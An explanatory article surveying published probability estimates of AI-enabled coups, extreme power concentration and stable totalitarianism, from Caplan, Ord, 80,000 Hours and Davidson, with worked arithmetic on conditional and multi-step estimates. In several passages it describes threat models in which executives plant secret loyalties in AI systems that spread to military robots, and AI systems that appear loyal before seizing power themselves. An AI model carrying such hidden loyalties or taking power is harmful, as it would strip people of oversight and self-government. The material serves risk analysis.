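# Published Probability Estimates of Catastrophic AI-Enabled Power Concentration

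## What is being estimated, and what a probability needs to state

AI-enabled power concentration is a possible outcome in which a small group of humans uses artificial intelligence (AI) to gain very large, unchecked power over everyone else. The group could be a head of state and a few aides, the executives of an AI company, or some senior officers. Published estimates of the chance that something like this happens run from well under 1% to about 25%. They vary partly because researchers, forecasters and organizations disagree about AI, and partly because the estimates refer to different events, places and periods.

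Rulers have always needed soldiers to obey, officials to carry out decisions, and a large workforce to produce goods and pay taxes. Any of these people can refuse, leak or strike, which spreads power through a society even under a dictator. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research institute Forethought, argues that sufficiently advanced AI would remove this constraint, because a leader could replace those people with systems that obey one person. The argument concerns systems far beyond those available when the report appeared in April 2025. They would be better than the best human experts at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design, and able to run robots that do a soldier's job. Access to such systems might also be very uneven. Training costs already limit the field to a few developers, and a developer whose AI can do AI research might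 get far ahead of the rest, which would leave a few executives or officials with much stronger tools than anyone who might check them.

### Four outcomes

Democratic backsliding is the gradual weakening of elections, courts and civil liberties in a democracy. Typically, an elected leader works within the political system, filling the courts and the legislature with loyalists and changing the law to widen his own powers. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), a podcast interview, Davidson gives Venezuela as the best case study. It was a fairly healthy democracy in the middle of the twentieth century, and by 2020 most observers regarded it as authoritarian, yet it is hard to name the day it changed. Once a leader has removed the last effective check, scholars call it an executive coup, or self-coup. AI could speed up this process. Governments often hold legal powers that they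 lack the staff to use, and cheap AI labor would let a leader use them fully, especially against opponents. AI that follows orders would also replace officials who might refuse an order or tell a journalist about it.

An AI-enabled coup is the seizure of a country's government by a small group that relies on AI systems in place of human supporters. Davidson and colleagues think a single person might manage it, even in an established democracy. They describe three ways the danger could arise. Armies and ministries could openly build AI systems to obey one leader. A company's chief executive could plant a hidden loyalty in the company's AI systems and have them build it into each generation they design, until it reaches the army's robots. Or a handful of insiders could keep the strongest systems to themselves and use them to break into military networks or build weapons in secret.

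The plotters would not need the whole army. Davidson, following the political scientist Naunihal Singh, treats a coup as a contest over expectations, in which soldiers do not want to fight one another and so go along with whoever seems to have won already. On this account, it could be enough for a tenth of an automated force to be secretly loyal to the plotters, provided that the rest stands aside. The boundary of the outcome is not sharp, however. Davidson and colleagues also discuss coups in which human officers seize power and AI supplies only the hacking, propaganda or strategy, and an estimate may be quite different if it counts such cases.

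Extreme power concentration concerns the whole world. *Extreme power concentration* (updated December 2025), from the careers-advice organization 80,000 Hours, defines the term as a few people having the power to make all of the important decisions about the future. Rose Hadshar, who wrote the article, also co-wrote the coup report. Seizing a government is only one way to get there. A company or a country might grow so rich on AI labor that it could buy or ignore other institutions, and control over the news and the AI advisers people rely on might keep everyone else from noticing in time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a similar extreme, with almost all global power in a single country, company or person. The two descriptions do not quite match, since a country that dominated the world could still hold elections at home.

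Stable totalitarianism is totalitarian rule that lasts for millennia or forever. Totalitarianism is a harsh form of autocracy in which the state forces the entire population into complete subservience through mass violence, surveillance and an official ideology. According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, such a regime would have to emerge, dominate all or a substantial part of the world, and entrench itself indefinitely to ruin humanity's whole future. No regime has come near that. The Nazis ruled Germany for 12 years and the Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia for four, and foreign armies brought down both. Internal resistance or trouble over the succession has ended other regimes. AI might weaken all of these threats to a regime. It could give one state a decisive military lead and expose dissidents before they organize, and an AI system could keep pursuing a dictator's goals,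 unchanged, long after his death.

The stakes rise from backsliding to stable totalitarianism, but one outcome does not necessarily lead to the next. A coup may not last. Davidson gives the example of Ghana, where soldiers took power but eventually handed it back to a more democratic government because so many parts of society disliked how they ran the country. He adds that sufficiently powerful AI might let a junta replace the people who will not cooperate. A coup can also happen in an autocracy, where there is no democracy to lose. And a successful coup gives its leaders control of only one government, while no government today makes all of the world's important decisions. A coup in the United States or China would come closest to giving its leaders that much power, if the country also led in AI.

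Power can also become extremely concentrated without a coup. 80,000 Hours illustrates this with an imaginary company, Apex AI, that wins seats on the council in charge of American AI development. By 2035 its executives and those of a second company could seize the council, but they don't need to, because their systems draft most of the proposals, assess the options and filter what the other members read.

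Concentrated rule also does not have to be totalitarian. Under a benevolent dictator, people might be rich and left alone but have no say in how they are governed. 80,000 Hours considers this possible but does not count on it, and thinks much would be lost even then. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that concentration alone does not establish catastrophe. Anyone who claims that concentration leads to catastrophe has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail.

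Extreme power concentration can happen without a coup, so someone can consistently rate it as more likely than a coup. Some published estimates cover something broader than any of the four outcomes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which experts see anonymized answers and may revise their own. One of the risks it covers is a concentration of power and resources that leads to an unfair distribution of benefits and more inequality, which could happen with every elected government still in place.

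### Human power grabs and misaligned AI takeover

In each of the four outcomes, humans hold the power at the end. Misaligned AI takeover is a different event, in which AI systems seize power for goals of their own. The two have much in common, because a system strong enough to overpower a state for its own ends could also do it for an owner. They differ in whose goals the systems serve, which may be hard to tell from outside.

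Even from inside, it may be hard to tell whether people or AI systems hold power. Davidson and colleagues argue that the risk of a coup exists whether or not engineers learn to align AI, meaning to make it pursue the goals they intend. If they succeed, they can align it to one person. If they fail and do not notice, a plotter may stage a coup with systems that only appear loyal, and the coup may succeed until the systems take power themselves. 80,000 Hours limits its article to concentration in human hands but concedes that there is no clean line between human and AI control and that many scenarios will involve some of both. Gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence bit by bit as AI takes over the work of the economy and the state, is also hard to classify because it could leave a few people in control or nobody.

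An estimate needs to state how it classifies cases that involve both a human power grab and an AI takeover. Otherwise, someone who adds the two probabilities could count a coup that ends in an AI takeover twice. The risk of AI takeover can also reduce the risk of a human power grab, because a would-be dictator who suspects that his AI might turn on him has a reason not to rely on it.

### The four parts of a usable estimate

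Suppose a forecaster writes, "The chance of an AI coup is 5%." This omits most of what a reader needs to interpret the estimate. A usable version would be: "If AI systems can do the work of soldiers and civil servants by the end of 2030, there is a 5% chance that a group of at most twenty people will use AI systems in place of human supporters to take control of the national government of at least one G20 country between 2031 and 2040." This version states an outcome, a place, a time horizon and a condition, and changing any of them can change the probability.

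The outcome is the event being predicted, and small differences in how it is defined can change the estimate a great deal. 80,000 Hours cites a survey of AI researchers whose combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. For the full automation of labor, which sounds nearly the same, the forecast didn't reach 50% until 2116. In the imaginary coup estimate, a reader would still want to know whether a junta that collapses after a week counts.

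The place matters because an estimate for "at least one G20 country" covers nineteen countries. The probability for the United States alone cannot be higher and is almost certainly lower.

The time horizon is the period within which the event must occur to count. If the risk of a coup were 5% in every decade from 2031 to 2100, the chance of at least one coup over those seven decades would be 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%. Two people who agree about the danger can thus publish 5% and 30% because one estimates the risk through 2040 and the other through 2100. An estimate for stable totalitarianism needs to state both the date by which the regime must arise and how long it must then last.

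The condition is whatever the forecaster supposes to be true. A conditional probability is the chance of an event on the supposition that something else happens. An unconditional probability is its chance given all that one knows, with nothing supposed. The imaginary 5% is conditional, and to convert it the forecaster needs two more numbers: the chance that the condition holds, and the chance of a coup if it does not. Say that these are 20% and 0.5%. Then

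P(coup) = 0.20 × 5% + 0.80 × 0.5% = 1.4%

and the same person, with the same beliefs, could report either 5% or 1.4%.

Much of the uncertainty lies in the conditions that an estimate assumes. 80,000 Hours gives several reasons why power might stay spread out: AI may never become capable enough, automated AI research may not give any one developer a lasting lead, competition may put equally good systems into many hands, and voters, media and regulators may react in time. A forecaster who assumes that AI can do nearly all human work excludes the chance that it falls short, so the resulting figure will look alarming next to one that includes that chance.

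### Judgement, averages and rules

Published estimates of this risk are judgemental probabilities, which express a person's confidence and are not calculated from past cases. For ordinary coups, Davidson and colleagues cite more than 200 successful ones between 1950 and 2010, or over three a year. But mature democracies have hardly ever suffered a coup, so the rate depends on which countries one includes, and none of these coups used machines in place of soldiers. A forecaster can start from this record, but how much to adjust it is a matter of opinion. One outcome can't show whether a 5% forecast was right, but one can check a forecaster's record over many forecasts, because about one in twenty of the events that a good forecaster rates at 5% should happen.

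A group estimate depends on how the individual answers are combined. Suppose five forecasters answer the question about the G20 with 0.5%, 1%, 5%, 8% and 40%. The median (the middle answer) is 5%. The mean (the sum divided by five) is 10.9%, mostly because of the 40% answer. If that answer had been 80%, the mean would have risen to 18.9% and the median would not have changed. The median describes a typical respondent but hides a worried minority. The mean includes the minority's concern, but one careless answer can dominate it. When most people think an event is very unlikely, the mean can be ten times the median.

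Resolution criteria are the written rules for deciding whether a forecast event has happened. Forecasting platforms need them to score or pay forecasters, but an essay can give a probability without them. Criteria for a military coup are fairly easy to write, since a coup usually has a date, a broadcast and a new government. Backsliding is harder to define. 80,000 Hours calls the line between backsliding and an executive coup "blurry and political", and a question writer might have to borrow a threshold from a body such as V-Dem, a research institute that classifies countries as democracies or autocracies. For extreme power concentration, someone would first have to settle which decisions count as important. Stable totalitarianism is harder still, because no one alive today could confirm that a regime had lasted for millennia. A resolvable question has to ask about something nearer in time,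 such as what kind of government a country has on a given date.

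## Estimates of lasting totalitarianism and dystopia made before current AI

The economist Bryan Caplan put the chance of a lasting world totalitarian government at 5% in *The totalitarian threat* (2008), a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008). This outcome, stable totalitarianism, is the most extreme of the four. AI plays almost no part in his argument. Most other writers on catastrophic risk before 2021 either gave no figure for lasting dictatorship or grouped it with other dangers.

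### Why the twentieth-century regimes fell

Caplan concludes that the main totalitarian regimes, which were short-lived, could have lasted much longer. This matters because regimes that always collapse within a few decades would hardly count as a global catastrophic risk.

Nazi Germany is Caplan's clearest case. Once Hitler was dictator, he faced no serious opposition at home, and only a crushing military defeat removed him. Caplan thinks Hitler would have ruled for life if he had followed his generals' advice to pursue a less aggressive foreign policy.

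Stalin and Mao ruled for life, and their systems softened only after successors took over. Khrushchev killed far fewer people than Stalin and released most of the slave laborers. In 1985 the Soviet leadership, short of reliable veterans of the Stalin years, appointed the 54-year-old Mikhail Gorbachev, whose moderate reforms escalated until the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. In China, Deng Xiaoping won a brief power struggle after Mao's death in 1976 and effectively privatized agriculture. China remained an authoritarian dictatorship but no longer tried to remake its people.

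Caplan rejects the common explanation that these systems were simply unworkable, because Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions to death, and the reforms began when conditions were comparatively good. In his view, the new leaders were no longer willing to sacrifice lives and wealth for the system. They had lost faith in it largely because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier, and senior officials were the most likely to see this firsthand.

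A regime could shut out the rest of the world, as North Korea and Communist Albania did. But without foreign ideas it falls behind economically and militarily, and may become so weak that its neighbors can remove it at little risk. Totalitarian rulers therefore have to choose between exposing their successors to demoralizing comparisons and falling behind. This dilemma disappears if no freer country remains. A totalitarian world government could stagnate for centuries without danger to itself. Caplan thinks that a handful of totalitarian states, like the three in George Orwell's novel *1984*, would also be more stable than the regimes of the twentieth century, since each would only have to keep pace with other stagnant societies.

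### What technology and world government could change

On Caplan's account, the technologies to fear are those that help a regime control who succeeds its leaders. After Stalin, jailing a few thousand dissidents a year was enough to keep the Soviet population in fear, so better surveillance of the public would add little. The danger to the regime comes from secret sceptics inside the party. Caplan imagines brain scans that expose them, drugs that make people docile, and genetic tests used to keep independent-minded people out of the party or prevent their birth. Life extension would instead keep the same leader in power, and he suggests that Stalin and Mao might still be ruling if medicine had been good enough.

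He notes the objection from critics of Orwell that photocopiers and fax machines helped people behind the Iron Curtain organize, but replies that past technology is a poor guide to the effects of future technology. He also concedes that a drugged or genetically uniform population might obey without much violence, as in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. It isn't clear whether his estimate would include a government like that.

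Caplan saw world government as the political danger. He thought it improbable in the near future because countries had recently been splitting up, but he took the European Union as evidence that old rivals can gradually unite without conquest. Other regions might copy it, and the blocs might later merge. Fear of global threats could speed this up, for example if a world environmental agency grew into a political union. He therefore warned that a campaign to unite the world against catastrophe could cause a worse catastrophe.

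### The 5% and its conditional figures

The estimate refers to a world totalitarian government that emerges within the next 1,000 years and then lasts for 1,000 years or more. Caplan calls the 5% his unconditional probability and adds four conditional ones:

| What Caplan supposes | His probability |
|---|---|
| Nothing (unconditional) | 5% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and parents remain free to use it as they like | 3% |
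| The same technology, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall in 1,000 years | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

He does not give the chance that the number of countries falls to one, but his other figures limit it. The unconditional probability has to be at least as large as the part of it that comes from worlds with a single country:

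25% × P(one country) ≤ 5%, so P(one country) ≤ 20%

If Caplan's figures are consistent, his own probability of a single country must be close to this ceiling. If it were lower, the rest of his 5% would have to come from futures in which a totalitarian government rules the world while several countries remain, which is close to a contradiction. He gives such a government only a 0.1% chance if the number of countries does not fall. If he would also say 0.1% when the number falls but stays above one, then the chance of a single country is (5 − 0.1) / (25 − 0.1), or 19.7%.

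This is hard to reconcile with his statement two pages earlier that over a few centuries world government "seems likely to gradually emerge." If "likely" means at least 50%, the single-country futures alone would contribute at least 12.5%, more than double his 5% total. He may have meant a looser union, in which countries give up much of their sovereignty but still exist, or he may have chosen each figure separately without checking that they were consistent. Keeping both the 5% total and a 50% chance of a single state requires cutting the 25% estimate for that case to 10% or less.

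Caplan's estimate depends much less on who controls genetic screening than on the number of countries. The probability rises about threefold, from 3% to 10%, if governments control the technology instead of leaving people free to use it, but 250-fold if there is a single country instead of a stable number of them. Caplan gives no figure for a future in which cheap screening never arrives, so readers can't work out how likely he thinks regulation is.

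Because these are conditional probabilities, the difference between 3% and 10% may also reflect other features of a state that would regulate genetic screening, not only the effect of the regulation. A state that controls which children people may have is probably intrusive in other ways too, so Caplan could reasonably rate totalitarianism as more likely under it even if genetic screening itself made no difference.

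### The evidence behind the number

The 5% is in effect the product of two judgements, a 20% chance that the world becomes one country and a 25% chance that this country turns totalitarian and stays so for a millennium. The history in Caplan's chapter bears on both only indirectly. On the first, the growth of the European Union points toward a single country and the recent run of secessions points away from it.

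The second is harder, since no world government has ever existed. Its 25% also combines two steps that he does not separate: a world government turning totalitarian, and then lasting 1,000 years. The chances could be 50% for each, or 28% and 90%. His historical cases help explain why a regime without rivals might last longer than the Soviet Union did, but they can't show whether it would last 200 years or 2,000. None of the three regimes he discusses at length lasted even a century. He says that there are few observations, and that the collapse of the Soviet bloc was so interconnected that it basically counts as one.

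Caplan acknowledges that his estimate is a guess. He gives a number because economists like to make people state one, and because calling two risks "serious" does not show which is greater. Although the estimate is not a measurement, this is a good reason to publish it.

Caplan discusses AI in a footnote. Nick Bostrom, one of the book's editors, had suggested in a 2006 paper that a country that made a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology might subjugate the others and form a world government without democracy. Caplan thought this highly implausible because modern communications would keep any country from monopolizing a breakthrough for long enough. He expected world government to arise democratically or not at all. His 5% estimate therefore leaves out nearly all of the risk from the route that worries Davidson and colleagues, who think a developer with automated AI research might pull far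 ahead of everyone else. If they are right, a world state is more likely than Caplan assumed. By his account of succession, totalitarian rule would also be more likely to last, because an AI system could keep following a dead dictator's instructions, leaving no successor to lose faith.

Caplan does not seem to have published a revised figure. His October 2005 preview of the chapter on the economics website Econlib described the succession problem and the danger of world government but gave no probability. In August 2008 he repeated the 5% in another Econlib post. He wrote that a world totalitarian order was probably more likely than most people think, but that he had never lost a night's sleep over it, and that anyone who feared for their own future because of the chapter was taking him too seriously. His estimate is compatible with his lack of worry, because a 5% risk spread over 1,000 years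 can be very small for anyone now alive. The host of a later 80,000 Hours podcast interview introduced him as sceptical that AI would bring extreme, rapid change, so he may still hold the view in his footnote. 80,000 Hours' own estimate for stable totalitarianism is below 1%, from a rough calculation that starts with AI.

### Ord's table in *The Precipice*

The philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) is about existential catastrophes, meaning events that destroy humanity's long-term potential. These include extinction and unrecoverable dystopia, in which humanity survives but cannot escape a very bad state of the world. Ord's definition therefore includes stable totalitarianism if it is worldwide and permanent.

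The book has a table with his personal estimate of the chance that each danger leads to an existential catastrophe within about 100 years. The researcher Michael Aird copied the estimates into a public database, Aird (2020):

| Cause of existential catastrophe by 2120 | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | about 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | about 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen anthropogenic (human-caused) risks | about 1 in 30 |
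| Other anthropogenic risks | about 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | about 1 in 10,000 |
| Other natural risks, in total | about 1 in 10,000 |
| All causes together | about 1 in 6 |

Dystopia has no row of its own in Ord's table. It falls under "other anthropogenic risks," because humans would bring it about and Ord discusses it in the book, so it is not an unforeseen risk. Aird describes this row as including nanotechnology but not limited to it. The row's 1 in 50 estimate therefore covers dystopia, nanotechnology and any other foreseen human-caused danger without its own row. Ord doesn't divide up the estimate, so dystopia's share could be anywhere from almost none of it to almost all.

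The figure of 1 in 50 could be read as a ceiling on Ord's estimate of dystopia, but only if no dystopia falls under "unaligned AI." In an interview that Aird quotes, Ord explained his 1 in 10 estimate for unaligned AI as a 50% chance of creating something more intelligent than humanity this century, multiplied by a 20% chance that we do not come through the transition in charge of our future. If a dictator ruled the world through obedient AI, a human would still be in charge, but humanity as a whole would not. The label "unaligned AI" suggests that this case is excluded, but Ord's explanation leaves some room for it.

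There are other reasons not to rely heavily on the 1 in 50 estimate. Aird's *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* records Ord's warning that his figures are meant to show only the right order of magnitude. The figures also allow for the efforts he expects people to make against these risks. If people carried on as they were, he would put the total existential risk at about 1 in 3, but he gives no such alternative for dystopia.

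### Other figures before 2021, and where they are missing

Aird built the database because the existing evidence was very narrow. In the post introducing it, *Database of existential risk estimates* (2020, signed MichaelA), he noted that a single informal survey from 2008 kept coming up in discussions of extinction risk and had probably influenced people's careers, including his own. He also listed reasons to distrust all such estimates. Many are quick guesses, it is often unclear what they measure, and the people who make them are usually those most worried about the subject. Many of the estimators had probably also seen each other's numbers, so their agreement is weak evidence.

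His copy of 20 May 2020 has no entry for dystopia or totalitarianism. A later export of the database, *xrisk questions*, includes Caplan's four conditional figures. The closest other early estimates in it answer a different question, whether Earth will eventually be controlled by a "singleton," meaning a world order with a single decision-maker at the top. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, gave this 72%, and the researcher Pablo Stafforini gave it 70%.

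Neither figure is an estimate of dystopia, because a singleton could be a dictator, an AI system or a democratic world government. Neither man set a date. Their answers show how far people disagree about the chance of a single state, the most important part of Caplan's estimate. Replacing his implied 20% with 70% and keeping his 25% would give 17.5%, more than three times his estimate of 5%.

In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom surveyed participants at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford. They asked for the chance that each of several dangers would kill at least a million people, kill at least a billion, or cause human extinction before 2100. The dangers were superintelligent AI, natural and engineered pandemics, nanotechnology weapons and accidents, nuclear war, nuclear terrorism, and wars in general. The median answer for extinction from any cause was 19%. The survey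 contains no estimates for lasting totalitarianism or dystopia.

The survey's list did not include totalitarian government, although Bostrom's own book had a chapter on it in the same year. Caplan cites an estimate of 65 million civilian deaths under Maoist China, most of them outside war, and a similar future regime would fit none of the survey's categories. Because the list was organized by deaths, it would also miss a lasting dictatorship that killed few people. The survey reportedly had only 13 participants, so even a question about dictatorship would have produced an unreliable estimate. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, Beard and colleagues complain that existential risk researchers still often rely on claims from poorly conducted exercises when more rigorous estimates exist. They recommend wider use of Delphi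 studies and other structured ways of questioning experts.

Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong's 2015 report for the Global Challenges Foundation, *12 Risks that Threaten Human Civilisation*, includes a category called "Future Bad Global Governance." For most of the risks, Pamlin and Armstrong estimated the probability of an "infinite impact" within 100 years. Beard and colleagues describe an infinite impact as the end of all human life or a collapse of civilization with no recovery. According to a passage from Beard and colleagues that Aird quotes, Pamlin and Armstrong believed that the probability of bad governance having such an impact could not be quantified.

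They did give estimates for other risks, including 0.00003% for a supervolcano and 0.5% for an "uncertain risk" that covers, among other things, physics experiments and the search for extraterrestrial life. Governance may be harder to estimate than supervolcanoes, which have left a geological record. The threshold also fits this outcome poorly, because a world dictatorship could last forever without civilization collapsing, and under a strict reading it would then not count as an infinite impact.

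## Estimates reached by multiplying steps

One way to estimate the chance of an unfamiliar event is to split it into steps, give each step a probability, and multiply. 80,000 Hours did this for stable totalitarianism and arrived at about 0.3% over roughly a century. Tom Davidson used a similar calculation to explain his 10% estimate for an AI-enabled coup in the United States, although he gave the 10% figure before the steps.

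### How the method works

Suppose that an outcome requires three things, A, B and C. Its probability is then

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, if A happens) × P(C, if A and B happen)

P(A) is unconditional, but the other two factors are conditional probabilities, and treating them as unconditional can make the estimate badly wrong. Suppose a country has a 10% chance of a financial crash in the next decade, a 10% chance of a coup, and a 50% chance of a coup if there is a crash. The chance of both is 10% × 50%, or 5%. Multiplying the two unconditional probabilities would give 1%.

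The product is also the probability of only one path to the outcome. If the outcome can happen without B, the forecaster has to estimate the probability of that path separately and add it.

The method is attractive when there is no record of past cases. Hardly anyone can say much about whether a dictatorship will last for millennia, but AI researchers can say something about what the technology will allow, and historians know a good deal about rulers who tried to stay in power for life. Readers who disagree with the result can also replace the number they reject with their own, which they can't do with Caplan's 5% because he doesn't say how he reached it.

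### The 80,000 Hours calculation for stable totalitarianism

80,000 Hours uses three steps and gives these probabilities:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Feasibility: future technologies, particularly AI, make entrenchment technically possible | 25% |
| Attempt: a leader or group tries to use the technology to entrench their rule | 25% |
| Success: they gain a decisive advantage over their rivals and entrench their rule | 5% |

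The product is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.003125, or 0.3125% (1 in 320). 80,000 Hours gives 0.3%, "or about 1 in 330," probably because it rounded the percentage before converting it. The difference is trivial next to the uncertainty in the three inputs. The organization calls its estimate a rough back-of-the-envelope calculation, says it is unsure of every number, and invites readers to try others. When it posted the article on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people interested in doing good effectively, it described the problem as an "emerging challenge" and said it had already updated the article in response to feedback.

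Changing one step at a time gives the following results:

| Change | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.31% |
| Feasibility, attempt or success doubles | 0.63% |
| Feasibility or attempt becomes certain | 1.25% |
| Success rises from 5% to 50% | 3.1% |
| Success becomes certain | 6.25% |

Doubling any one estimate doubles the result, but the 5% estimate for success could rise twentyfold, while the 25% estimates for feasibility and attempt could rise at most fourfold. Even if the technology were certain to arrive, the other two estimates would give only 1.25%. With feasibility and attempt at 25% each, the total passes 1% only if the chance of success exceeds 16%. The result therefore depends most on the success estimate, which also has the least evidence behind it.

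#### Feasibility

*AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, is the most extensive discussion of feasibility that 80,000 Hours knows of. Forethought dates it to October 2022. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people can. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed statement of someone's goals far into the future, and to build institutions that competently pursue those goals for millions, perhaps trillions, of years.

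*AGI and Lock-in* starts from the reasons human institutions drift. Members die or retire, and their successors want different things, as Khrushchev and Gorbachev did. An institution run by digital systems would have no succession problem, because engineers can copy such systems exactly, store the copies in many places, repair any change with error-correcting codes, and move the systems to new hardware before the old hardware wears out. It could still lose a war, so the paper's strongest claim concerns an institution that begins with the backing of most of the world's economic and military power.

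If this is right, entrenchment would probably be feasible once AGI exists, and the main uncertainty in the feasibility step is whether AGI arrives within the century. With a 90% chance of feasibility given AGI, the 25% figure implies at most a 28% chance of AGI in the next hundred years. That is low compared with the forecasts of AI researchers, who gave human-level automation a 50% chance by 2047 or by 2116, depending on the wording of the question. Both dates fall within roughly a century. Using 50% for AGI and keeping the 90% raises the feasibility step to 45% and the total to 0.56%.

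That correction is fairly small. *AGI and Lock-in* could matter more for the success step, which requires both gaining a decisive advantage and then holding power indefinitely. If a dominant regime with AGI could almost certainly last, nearly all the doubt in the 5% must be about gaining dominance. *AGI and Lock-in* is much less useful on that question because its strongest claim assumes dominance.

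#### Attempt

The 25% chance that someone tries also looks low. 80,000 Hours notes that about half of all countries are autocracies, according to V-Dem, and that citizens in a fifth of countries cannot vote for party leaders or legislators. Some rulers have also tried to extend their lives. Kim Il-Sung, the founder of North Korea, funded longevity research and received blood transfusions from young people. Nursultan Nazarbayev, who ruled Kazakhstan for nearly three decades, spent millions of dollars in state funds on life extension, with little result.

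If ten governments obtain the technology and each is equally likely to try, independently of the others, a 25% chance of at least one attempt means a chance of less than 3% per government. This seems very optimistic for a group that includes several dictatorships.

The total isn't necessarily too low, because the chance of an attempt and the chance of success both depend on what counts as an attempt. If every half-hearted plan counts, an attempt is close to certain, but the average attempt is less likely to succeed. A 100% chance of an attempt and a 1.25% chance of success give the same total of 0.31%. A reader has reason to raise the total only if they believe the additional attempts would be about as dangerous as those 80,000 Hours had in mind.

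#### Success

80,000 Hours puts the chance of success at 5% because a would-be eternal dictator would have to solve technical problems, overcome fierce resistance and anticipate countless social and technical changes. It adds that the true figure could be much higher or lower. The 5% is low partly because 80,000 Hours expects other countries to resist, so the 0.3% already includes that response. It suggests that people might work on the problem partly to make sure those countries do resist.

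This step also does not match the events that the estimate covers. 80,000 Hours lists four pathways to stable totalitarianism. A totalitarian state could become so powerful that it dominates the world. International institutions, given strong powers to prevent catastrophes, could fall into the hands of totalitarian actors. Someone in a democracy could use AI to destroy its institutions. Finally, a totalitarian government could entrench itself in one large country forever while the rest of the world stays free. In this last case, the government would not have to invent the technology, since it could buy, copy or steal it from abroad.

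As worded, the success step excludes a government that bought its surveillance system from a more advanced country, because such a government does not have a decisive advantage over its rivals. "Rivals" could mean only domestic opponents, but that reading is strained, since 80,000 Hours uses "decisive advantage" in its description of world domination to mean superiority over the rest of the world. The omission may be large, because 80,000 Hours says in the same article that control of a single very powerful country may be the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future.

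Suppose, for illustration, that a leader who tries has a 15% chance of entrenching himself in one large country without dominating any others, on top of the 5% chance of success with a decisive advantage. The success step becomes 20% and the total 1.25%, four times the published figure. The 15% could easily be too high, since the regime would have to survive for millennia beside countries that might be richer and better armed. Foreign armies removed the Khmer Rouge, although a large nuclear power would be much harder to invade than Cambodia was. A permanent dictatorship in one country would also be less bad than one that ruled everybody, so separate estimates would be clearer.

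### Davidson's estimates for a coup in the United States

In August 2025, AXRP host Daniel Filan asked Davidson how high he thought the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States was. Davidson said 10%, but called the number "very made up". He said it was also roughly his probability for an AI takeover.

Filan then asked why the estimate was 10% and not higher or lower. Davidson began with the conditions he considers fairly likely. Probably only a few companies will develop superintelligent AI. Because the government has the army and the security agencies, it could take a lot of control over how they use the AI. Otherwise, the power will stay with the companies, whose chief executives face few effective checks. He also expects executives to use AI to increase their own influence, at least slightly. As an example, he said Elon Musk was changing the chatbot Grok's instructions so that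 it would promote political views Musk likes.

He was less sure about two other conditions. One is that an executive decides to do something as egregious as planting a secret loyalty in the company's AI. The executive might not be willing to go that far, or other people might have put checks in place by the time it is possible. The other is that the plan works. Earlier in the AXRP interview, Davidson had explained why it might not. A company's general-purpose AI would probably not control the army's robots and drones directly. Instead, it would help design hundreds of specialized systems for different equipment, and the plotters' hidden control would have to survive in all of them. Military contractors might review the designs, and the armed forces already watch for Chinese spies who might tamper with them. Davidson said he didn't know how hard this would be, but that it might be really hard.

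He suggested 40% for each of these two doubtful steps. This gives

40% × 40% = 16%

which is more than 10%. The conditions that he called fairly likely can explain the difference. If there is a 62.5% chance that all of them hold, the total is exactly 10%, and three conditions at 85% each come close to that. Davidson did not do this calculation. He said only that the steps put him in a rough range around 10%. The multiplication was a check on a number he already had in mind, whereas 80,000 Hours derived its total from its steps.

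As he talked, Davidson began to think that the answer should be higher. Company leaders could stage the coup, but so could the head of state, and he wondered whether to add the two routes together. Adding is correct only if the two can never both happen. If they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 minus the chance that neither does:

1 − (1 − 0.16)² = 29.4%

The answer also depends on how much the routes overlap:

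| Relation between the company and executive routes | If each is 16% | If each is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| They always happen together or not at all | 16% | 10% |
| They are independent | 29.4% | 19% |
| They never both happen | 32% | 20% |

A successful coup by a president would make a later one by a company less likely, which pushes the total probability toward the sum of the two routes' probabilities. But both routes are more likely if AI progress is fast, developers are few and oversight is weak, so the risks tend to be high in the same futures, which pushes the total down.

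The two routes are also probably not equally likely. Davidson's 40% figures fit the company route, because both of his doubts concern an executive who plants secret loyalties. A president would face different obstacles. He already commands the armed forces, and Davidson thinks it might be legal under current law to program military robots to follow the commander in chief, but Congress, the courts and the press could see much of what he did. Whatever the right number for that route, Davidson's remarks support a total between 10% and about 30%, and his published figure is at the bottom of that range.

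The estimate covers only the United States. Davidson gives no number for China or Russia, but he considers an executive coup worryingly likely in both because their leaders have already completed half or more of the steps. He says people in China would probably not call it a coup, since AI might simply cement the existing system.

#### The 30-year figure

Davidson set no time horizon on AXRP, but he had given one a month earlier in *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)* (2025), a podcast episode from the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from powerful technologies. He guessed that the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the next 30 years was about 10%. He would have said around 2% based on existing political trends alone, ignoring AI. The transcript of The Cognitive Revolution's repost of the episode, *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, confirms that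 he meant the United States.

The two interviews do not count as two pieces of evidence, because the same person gave the same number for the same country in both, within a few weeks.

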